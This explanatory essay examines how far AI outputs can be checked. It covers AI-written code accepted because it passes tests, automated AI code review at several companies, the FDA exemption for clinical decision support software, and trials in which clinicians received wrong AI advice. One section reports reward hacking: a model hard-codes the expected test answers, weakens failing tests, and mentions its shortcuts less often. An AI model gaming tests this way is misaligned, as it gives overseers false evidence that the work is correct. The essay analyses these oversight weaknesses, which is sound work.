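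For other outputs, nobody knows what formal statement to prove. A doctor can't derive a diagnosis from definitions, and there is no agreed definition of a fair summary or a good design. A proof kernel could check some steps, such as a dosage calculation, but the most important judgement would stay outside the proof. People might then wrongly treat the whole answer as verified because one part of it was.

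## Computer code accepted because it passes tests

Programmers test their code but rarely prove it correct. Testing means running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Colleagues traditionally read the code as well, but AI systems now write more code than people can read.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Someone who needed ten minutes to read a colleague's daily output in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours at the same pace.

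### Which changes people still read

A programmer usually proposes a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before merging it into the shared code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team has automated most of this reading. Claude runs the tests, and a second Claude agent reviews the change without seeing the first one's conversation. More agents then look for bugs and security holes. A classifier uses the change's risk to decide whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

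People who do review code look for less than they used to. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told O'Reilly that reviewers mostly skim for design problems and assume the code works. Anthropic still expected engineers to understand every line an agent wrote, at least for the time being. By October 2026, the team held that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

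Other developers are moving the same way. On one internal product at OpenAI, human review of pull requests is optional. Smith's *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (2026) reports that Copilot can now approve pull requests as well as comment on them. PyTorch, an open-source AI library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes by PyTorch's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Anthropic advises its customers to have a human owner of the code approve every change, so that no AI system signs off on AI work, but its own team follows a less strict practice.

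Meta has published the most detailed rules. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without waiting for a person to review them. A model trained on past changes predicts how likely each new one is to cause trouble, and RADAR considers only changes whose predicted risk is below a certain threshold.

| Who or what made the change | Main conditions for merging it without waiting for a person |
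|---|---|
| A conventional program that applies a fixed rule | People have approved the program once |
| An AI agent following standing instructions | No incidents and few reversals from those instructions in 60 days; predicted risk in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for approved instructions; an AI reviewer finds no risk |
| An engineer | An experienced author; no sensitive code; predicted risk normally in the lowest 5%; an AI reviewer finds no risk |

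The AI agents get a looser risk limit than the engineers, but they do routine jobs such as removing unused code. Only the first row relies on someone having checked the method itself. The other two rely largely on predictions, past results and an AI reviewer's opinion, so Meta's reason for relaxing review is not that people can easily check each change.

### What a passed test shows

A Python function is supposed to determine whether a year is a leap year. It tests whether the year is divisible by 4.

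```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The function passes all three tests but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The third test uses 2000, a century year for which the function gives the right answer, so it misses the error even though it seems to cover this rule.

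A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400. Someone testing random years would need about 400 tests for a 95% chance of hitting one, while someone who knows the full leap-year rule needs only one test, for 1900. The number of passed tests therefore means little unless the reviewer knows how the tests were chosen.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because the function and the test can't both be right. Occasionally the test is wrong. OpenAI found that tests from real software projects can reject valid solutions because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

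### What maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, scores AI-written fixes by tests alone. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before it and should still pass.

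METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the people who maintain these projects would accept the fixes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 bug reports. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

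The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much their judgements vary. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the human result, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI fixes. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

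The 296 fixes apparently included 31 that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports. The maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one report. Rejecting a fix because it failed the tests was therefore nearly always justified, even though passing them was a poor reason to accept it.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting passing fixes: the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something else, or it did not solve the problem. Better tests could have caught the last two kinds of fault, but tests can't be expected to catch the first. The Decoder emphasizes that many rejections were for such functional errors. Newer models did not consistently make fewer of these errors. Maintainers accepted many more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more passing fixes that did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet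 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

METR's figures probably overstate how often maintainers would reject code from current models. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also could not run the tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. This is the opinion of people who build Claude, but the improvement they describe is plausible. METR's finding about tests doesn't depend on which models it tested, because a test suite measures only part of what a maintainer wants.

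Developers trust a passed test less when an AI system wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether they would accept a change that had passed its automated checks without asking for more explanation. For changes that only added tests, 79.5% were willing if a person had written the change and 61.5% if an AI system had. The difference was largest for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. There, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes and 21 were more willing. The survey found no sign that experienced reviewers differed from others.

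*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and the percentages in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* imply the same number of respondents, so both papers may draw on a single survey. Respondents wanted credible evidence that someone had validated the code, and a person who would take responsibility for it. Both papers report what developers say they would do, which may differ from what they do when 30 changes are waiting for review.

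### Passing the tests without doing the task

The three leap-year tests would also accept this function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The code contains no rule, only the two years for which the tests expect "True". A model trained to pass tests can learn this form of reward hacking. A model with access to the tests can also weaken or delete one that fails. In Google's training run, the model took more shortcuts while mentioning them less, which shows that developers can't count on a model's written reasoning to reveal such behavior.

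In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes AI review of every internal pull request at OpenAI and warns that models may game the checks. Passing tests is much better evidence that code works if whoever wrote it never saw the tests. If a model revises its code until the tests pass, the pass is partly a result of those revisions and is weaker evidence that the code works on other inputs.

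Meta guards against some of this by not letting RADAR automatically merge changes from AI instructions with "test" in their name, so that people keep control of the testing system. Yet Meta's AI reviewer counts adding a test as a safe change. That is reasonable in the short run, since a new test can't break the product, but a poor test can make it look as if somebody had checked for later errors.

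### Tests from someone else

If the programmer who writes `is_leap` believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the programmer's own tests will repeat the mistake. Tests written by someone else are based on a separate understanding of the right answers, and they are also hard to game if the programmer can't see them.

Independent tests require a second person to understand the task well enough to predict correct results. That takes a minute for leap years, but for a large change it may be a substantial part of the work. Even independent tests can miss problems. The tests in METR's study came from the projects, not from the models, and maintainers still rejected many of the fixes that passed.

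### A second model as reviewer

AI review takes little human time and finds real problems. Anthropic calculated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced a team of review agents. That share is based on comments, some of which may be wrong.

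Developers disagree about how thorough such a reviewer should be. OpenAI accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. Wu's team at Anthropic chose to find as many bugs as possible and runs five to ten agents in parallel. The main drawback is the computing time, which can be considerable. According to InfoQ, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

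A second copy of Claude may not be a fully independent reviewer of code that the first copy wrote. It doesn't see the first copy's working conversation, so the first copy's reasoning can't mislead it, but it may miss the same kinds of errors. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. He found 51 cases in his own logs where a different model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The different model found a serious bug in 29 of them.

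The rate is striking, but it comes from one programmer's work, and he may have sought a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. The logs also lack a comparison with another review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. They are good evidence that one AI review misses many bugs, but weaker evidence that the second reviewer should be a different model.

An organization that drops human review relies on a reviewing model's approvals, which are harder to check than its objections. Anyone can check a reported bug, such as `is_leap` failing for 1900, by running the function. When the model finds no bugs, a person can only trust that result or search again.

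### Formally verified code

A formal proof can cover every input. For the leap-year function, it would have to show that the function returns "True" for exactly those years that are divisible by 4 but not by 100, or are divisible by 400. Nobody could prove this about the faulty function, because 1900 is a counterexample. As in mathematics, the proof checker doesn't depend on the author, but someone other than the author has to write or read the statement being proved.

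A statement of what a leap-year function must do is as long as a correct function, so the reviewer might as well read the function. Verification saves the reviewer much more work when the program is complicated and its requirements are simple. A fast sorting program can be hard to follow, but it has only two requirements: the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the same entries as the input.

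An AI system can write the proof, but a proof of those two conditions doesn't show that the program is fast enough or that another programmer could maintain it. Many requirements, such as making a screen less confusing, have no formal version to prove.

### Error rates after less human review

Companies that have reduced human review point to their error rates. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of changes merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team undid 20% more changes in total. These figures also leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as undiscovered security holes, and people who read less code may notice fewer mistakes.

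At Meta, RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should do better than others regardless of who or what reviews them.

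The risk score alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest. A fairer test would be to give human reviewers a random sample of the changes that qualify for RADAR and compare the results.

Careful human reading may also be the wrong standard of comparison, because many code changes don't get it. At Meta, code per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, which together suggest about three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Anthropic says that its customers' developers are stretched thin and that many pull requests are only skimmed.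 Volunteers have the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the growing number of open pull requests strains maintainers, who also have to judge whether each change fits the project's design.

These figures show delays and heavy workloads, but they don't measure how many bugs a reviewer catches at the end of a long queue. A company could measure this by planting known bugs in some changes and counting how many its reviewers find as their workload grows. The same experiment would show whether the AI reviewers do better.

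Software companies can tolerate more missed errors than many other organizations because they can often undo them. The Claude Code team releases changes gradually and can switch off a faulty feature quickly. This limits the harm from a broken button, but it can't retrieve private data that has already leaked.

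## The US rule that exempts medical software whose basis a clinician can review

Unlike many bad software changes, a drug can't be taken back once a patient has swallowed it, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. Developers may need the agency's clearance or approval before they sell a device, and they must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

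In 2016, the US 21st Century Cures Act exempted from medical device regulation some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments. One condition of the exemption, which is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is that a clinician can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation. The exemption is a clear example of a law that makes something like checkability a condition for less oversight.

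The exemption reduces the regulator's oversight of the software but leaves the clinician responsible for the patient. In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, Shiyi Xu (2026) describes a doctor who approves a wrong dose because an AI system invented a supporting citation. Xu writes that the doctor is primarily liable for malpractice under current American law. The clinician's review matters even more for exempt software, because the developer doesn't have to show the FDA that the software works.

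### The four criteria

The exemption applies to software functions, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated parts. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, a function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
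3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend them to "rely primarily" on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The document is guidance, so it doesn't bind developers or the FDA.

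Whether data counts as medical information or a pattern depends largely on how often it is measured. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyzes them remains a device. Medical information must also come from sources that the medical community understands and accepts, so a function that uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the diagnosis doesn't qualify for the exemption.

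A recommendation normally has to leave the professional a choice, so a list of treatments qualifies, even a ranked one, but an instruction to give one particular treatment does not. Software that advises patients or their families still counts as a device, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its advice.

Software that analyzes images also remains a device, whatever explanation comes with it. A program that ranks possible diagnoses based on the shape of an abnormality in a scan is a device, while one that ranks treatments based on a written diagnosis may be exempt. This distinction has little to do with how easily a clinician can check the result, since a radiologist could confirm the measured width of a tumor in seconds if the software drew the line on the scan. The FDA notes that it has regulated image-analysis products as devices for many years, and the criterion keeps them regulated.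 The difficulty of checking could still justify this in some cases, because a radiologist can confirm that a scan shows no tumor only by reading the whole scan.

### What a clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing several kinds of information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers can use other methods that also enable independent review. Only some of the recommended disclosures help a clinician check the software's recommendation for a particular patient.

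| Recommended disclosure | What a clinician can do with it |
|---|---|
| **About this patient** | |
| Which inputs the software uses, and how good the data must be | Compare the inputs with the patient's record |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected data | Supply or correct the data |
| How the software applied its logic, for example by matching the patient to criteria in a guideline | Repeat the matching |
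| **About the software in general** | |
| Intended users and patients | See whether the software is meant for such a patient |
| General method, such as statistical modeling or an expert panel | Judge whether the approach is reasonable |
| Data behind the software | See whether it included similar patients |
| Results of validation studies | See how well the software performed on average |

The general disclosures help a clinician decide whether to defer to the software. If a validation study found that the software's recommendations were right for 92 of 100 patients, that result gives a clinician as much reason to accept the eight wrong recommendations as the 92 right ones. The disclosures can still prevent mistakes. For example, a pediatrician who learns that the developer tested the software only on adults has good reason to ignore its recommendations.

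Repeating the match between patient and guideline comes closest to using a certificate. The FDA's numbered recommendations don't explicitly mention this matching, and the text after them says only that understanding it "will aid" the clinician. But the matching matters more in the agency's examples. One program that recommends treatments for depression fails to qualify for the exemption partly because it does not identify which clinical studies most closely matched the patient.

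The law doesn't specify how much a clinician must be able to do. Before the FDA issued any guidance, FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* argued that clinicians need to understand only the clinical basis of a recommendation, not the code. The FDA's first draft guidance was more demanding, because it described redoing the work rather than checking it. According to *Genetic database software as medical devices* (2018), the draft expected users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own.

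The current guidance no longer uses that test, but it also doesn't require the review to take less effort than redoing the work. The clinician needs only enough time and training to do the review. A program could therefore qualify by listing dozens of clinical studies that would take all afternoon to read, as long as the decision could wait that long. The FDA now advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, which should help.

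### Why urgent decisions fail

The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation for an urgent decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that detects signs of sepsis or stroke in a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if it shows all its reasons.

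The FDA adds that a check must fit within the time available, as well as take less effort than redoing the work. Checking an hour's analysis in three minutes saves a doctor a great deal of effort, but the check is useless if the doctor has to act within one minute. In such cases it's reasonable to keep the regulator involved, since the clinician's review can't replace the regulator's oversight.

The boundary is unclear, however. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt from the FDA's requirements, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is not. At a public meeting in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily disqualify software from the exemption. Use in intensive care doesn't automatically disqualify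 it either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA published its previous final guidance in September 2022, and Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces it. That version was stricter about software that gives a single answer. It treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so software that produced one failed the third criterion. The FDA reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when the software gives only one than when it gives a list.

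Software that gives a single answer still fails that criterion in 2026. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that the software legally remains a device but the agency does not plan to enforce the requirements for devices. The FDA's examples include a score for the risk of death after a lung transplant and a recommendation of one specific antibiotic.

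The condition that only one option be appropriate is hard to apply. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, and a clinician who already knows that only one does has little need for the software. For risk scores, the official at the March meeting described the condition as *providing* a single score being clinically appropriate, which is looser and could be met by almost any risk score.

The new guidance also drops the argument that single answers encourage automation bias. It cites no new evidence for the change, and its only reference on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper. But the old distinction between single answers and lists may not have protected patients much, since a busy clinician can take the first item on a ranked list.

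In 2022, the FDA advised developers to summarize the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation. It now advises them to summarize only the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user, which may or may not include the logic. A shorter description is easier to read, but it may leave out the part a clinician could have checked.

The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach to such software unchanged, but the move makes the FDA's reasoning clearer, because urgency now counts against software only to the extent that it prevents clinicians from reviewing the software's basis. On January 8, the National Law Review noted that some of the old wording remained, and the FDA removed it in the January 29 version.

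### A treatment guideline and a risk score

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists the treatments that clinical guidelines recommend for a patient with end-stage kidney failure, based on the diagnosis, test results and other details in the patient's record. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing.

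Suppose the tool lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood, and notes that the record contains no surgical history. The guideline advises against this treatment if earlier operations have badly scarred the abdomen. The kidney specialist asks the patient, learns of two major operations, and rules the treatment out. The conversation takes a minute, and the specialist doesn't need to know how the software works.

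The guideline serves as the specification. The specialist can confirm that a treatment fits the guideline but cannot tell from the tool alone whether the guideline is right for this patient. The tool could also omit a suitable treatment. A specialist would probably notice, because there are only a few treatments for kidney failure, but a less experienced clinician might not.

Now suppose an opaque model uses the same record to estimate a 31% risk that the patient will die within a year. The developer says it trained the model on 100,000 patients and that the model did well in a validation study. The specialist can confirm that the age and test results are correct, but can't tell from the record whether the risk is 31% or 15%. Even knowing whether the patient died within the year wouldn't show which figure was right.

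This model would have failed in 2022 because it produced a risk score, but in 2026 the outcome depends mainly on whether it meets the fourth criterion. The FDA's closest example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and doesn't explain which variables most influenced the recommendation.

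A developer could fix all three failings by disclosing more. If the developer of the kidney model did so, the model would presumably qualify for enforcement discretion. The specialist might then learn that the patient's age and a low level of protein in the blood had raised the score most. Like the highlighted words in the experiments on film and beer reviews, this would show what influenced the answer but wouldn't let anyone confirm or refute the 31%.

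A published formula would let the specialist recalculate the score and catch a software error, but the prediction itself would still depend on past results. The FDA's fourth criterion can therefore cover both software whose recommendations a clinician can check and software that a clinician can only decide whether to trust.

### Recommendations from language models

At the March meeting, the FDA's official said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Shiyi Xu argues that such models fail this test because the true basis of a recommendation is a set of probabilities inside the model that no clinician can inspect, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is only another output.

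This part of the argument requires an explanation that is faithful to the model's workings, but that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, as Fok and Weld argued. If "basis" means the clinical basis, as FDA Law Blog suggested, a language model can in principle supply it.

Xu's point about citations is stronger. A model may invent a source, or cite a real one that doesn't support its claim, and a clinician can discover this only by checking the source. In the hypothetical wrong-dose case, an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, which indicates poor kidney function, needs the blood thinner apixaban. Its prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg twice daily instead of 5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of at most 60 kg, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. This patient meets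 all three, but the model recommends 5 mg and cites guideline text that doesn't exist.

If the software had copied the rule from the real prescribing information and put the patient's values next to it, the doctor could have found the error with three comparisons. A doctor can check the recommendation only if the rule comes from the source rather than from the model. For alerts about drug interactions, the FDA recommends a direct link to a trusted source. That makes a check possible, but most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link.

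### Disclosure is not proof of review

Even if a developer discloses everything the FDA recommends, clinicians may approve the software's recommendations without reading any of it. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* (2023) warns that the line between recommending a decision and driving it blurs easily, so clinicians may rely heavily on tools that never needed formal approval. Drug-interaction alerts are among the functions the FDA says can be exempt. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, incorrect drug alerts often misled students, even though they could have looked the drugs up.

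The FDA acknowledges that developers may need to test whether their design meets the fourth criterion. But when asked at the March meeting what such a test should show, the official said the agency had no specific recommendations. The FDA may ask for test results if it has doubts about a product. The guidance gives no figures for how long clinicians take to review a recommendation or how many wrong ones they catch.

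One reply is that a regulator of products can't supervise every consultation. The U.S. Code's *§ 396. Practice of medicine* states that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use legally marketed devices in treating patients. On this view, developers are responsible for making review possible, and professional duty and malpractice law give clinicians a reason to do it. This division of responsibility is fair, but it doesn't ensure that clinicians review the software's recommendations. A clinician who sees 30 patients a day may not have time to look for a bad recommendation, or much inclination to after hundreds of good ones.

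### Intended and actual reviewability

The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do. Software that the developer designs and labels for independent review can therefore count as reviewable even if clinicians can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones in the time they have. A developer could measure how well clinicians tell them apart by giving them realistic cases, some with a wrong recommendation, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject with and without the disclosures.

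The law gives developers little reason to run this experiment. If clinicians accept most of the wrong recommendations, the developer has produced evidence against its own exemption. A competitor that writes good labels and measures nothing avoids that risk. A high acceptance rate in daily use wouldn't show whether clinicians catch errors, because they should accept nearly everything from software that is nearly always right.

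Relying on intended use is practical because a developer needs to know before release whether the software is a device, and nobody can measure its actual use until clinicians have it. As a safeguard, the U.S. Code lets the government bring a function back under device regulation if it finds that using the function is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. In making that finding, the government must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. It must also publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments.

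The safeguard is weaker than it looks because it depends on someone noticing the harm. Developers of exempt software don't have to file the injury reports that the FDA requires for devices. If a doctor approves a bad recommendation, the patient's record may show only that the doctor made a mistake.

Australia requires less than the United States. *Where Does Responsibility Lie* (2022) explains that the Australian regulator exempts software that only supports a professional's decisions, does not directly analyze medical images or signals from other devices, and is not meant to replace clinical judgement. None of these conditions requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whereas the US rule at least requires developers to provide something to review.

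The best defense of the American rule is that software outside the exemption can still reach patients. An opaque program that reads scans accurately can go through the FDA, which can examine evidence about its performance that no individual doctor could gather. The law thus relies on the FDA only when clinicians can't review the recommendations themselves. This is sensible if clinicians do review the recommendations from exempt software. If they don't, a wrong recommendation can reach a patient without the FDA having tested the software or the clinician having checked its advice.

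## Clinicians given wrong advice, with and without explanations

The FDA's exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested similar assumptions by giving clinicians some wrong advice, and in some trials they attached an explanation or a source.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

An influential early test, published in JAMA in 2023, predates the use of language models in clinics. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each case included the patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.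 They worked alone on two cases, with an AI model's predictions on six, and with advice from an imaginary colleague on one.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. One group of 226 clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, and the other 231 saw only the prediction. Without predictions, clinicians were 73% accurate, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

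| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of those, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the faults to be obvious and were surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80.

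As in Fok and Weld's lung cancer example, such a heatmap is good evidence against the model but not against the diagnosis, because people with thin bones get pneumonia too. To show that the diagnosis is wrong, a clinician still has to weigh the X-ray, symptoms and test results afresh.

The heatmap could still have prevented the harm. Clinicians who recognized it as nonsense and ignored the prediction would have been right about 73% of the time, as they were when working alone. Accuracy with biased predictions and heatmaps was about 64%, so some clinicians either did not recognize the fault or followed the prediction anyway. Jabbour stresses the need to understand what an explanation communicates, and clinicians don't learn to read heatmaps by treating patients.

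Heatmaps may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

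### Heart sounds and a failing system

A system can also work well for months and then break. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. They recruited 48 people, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a simulated AI system.

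The participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the moving on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The advice was just "normal" or "abnormal", without reasons.

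The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block of ten to 58.3% in the last. Since all the advice in the last block was wrong and each question had only two possible answers, they must have followed about 42% of it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. Their average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

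Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the advice, which measured their unaided accuracy. That accuracy did not decline significantly, so harder recordings can't explain the falling results. In the first block, when the system was good, people using it were less accurate than the system alone. From the second block on, they were less accurate with the system than without it. They therefore never achieved complementary performance, where people and the system together are more accurate than either alone.

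### Judging first

In the last block of the study by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who judged before seeing the advice ended up with 52.1% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had expected judging first to make people better at rejecting wrong advice. Instead, many who judged first reached a right answer themselves and then abandoned it when the system contradicted it.

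That was more reasonable than it sounds, given what they had read about the system. Suppose a physician is right on 75 of every 100 recordings, the system is right on 96, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the system will be right and the physician wrong on 24 recordings, and the reverse will happen on three. Someone who believes these figures should side with the system when the two disagree, because it will be right in eight out of nine disagreements. Physicians who judge a recording independently can therefore discover that they or the system made a mistake, but they can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

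The number of disagreements is more informative. In this example, the physician disagrees with a working system on about three recordings in ten, and with a system that is always wrong on seven or eight. The participants could have noticed such a change, but most apparently did not. Those who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, although these were no less accurate. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

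Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. If physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the system's advice, a hospital could automatically count how often the two disagreed across thousands of patients and investigate when disagreements became more frequent. This would help monitor the system even if it didn't help the physician with the patient at hand.

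A trial with a better AI system also found no clear advantage in having physicians answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when the model went first. The three-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

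One possible reason is that the model was less independent when it answered second. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. When the physician answered first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. Software could prevent this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives that answer.

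In a larger experiment with pictures of skin diseases, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also found the same final accuracy whether participants judged before or after seeing the AI's suggestions. They still recommend judging first, because more participants deferred to the AI throughout when its suggestions came first. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may preserve diagnostic skills, although it takes longer. These are reasonable arguments for trying it, but the evidence that it helps clinicians catch wrong advice is weak.

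### Written reasoning

A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, which are easier to understand than a heatmap. In 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

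In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning apparently made radiologists more willing to accept its right diagnoses but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. The researchers conclude instead that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw its reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw the standard output. They gave its right diagnosis in 90.8% to 94.0% of cases with the reasoning and in 81.2% to 90.1% with the standard output. (The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.) The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 80% of the cases instead of 75%.

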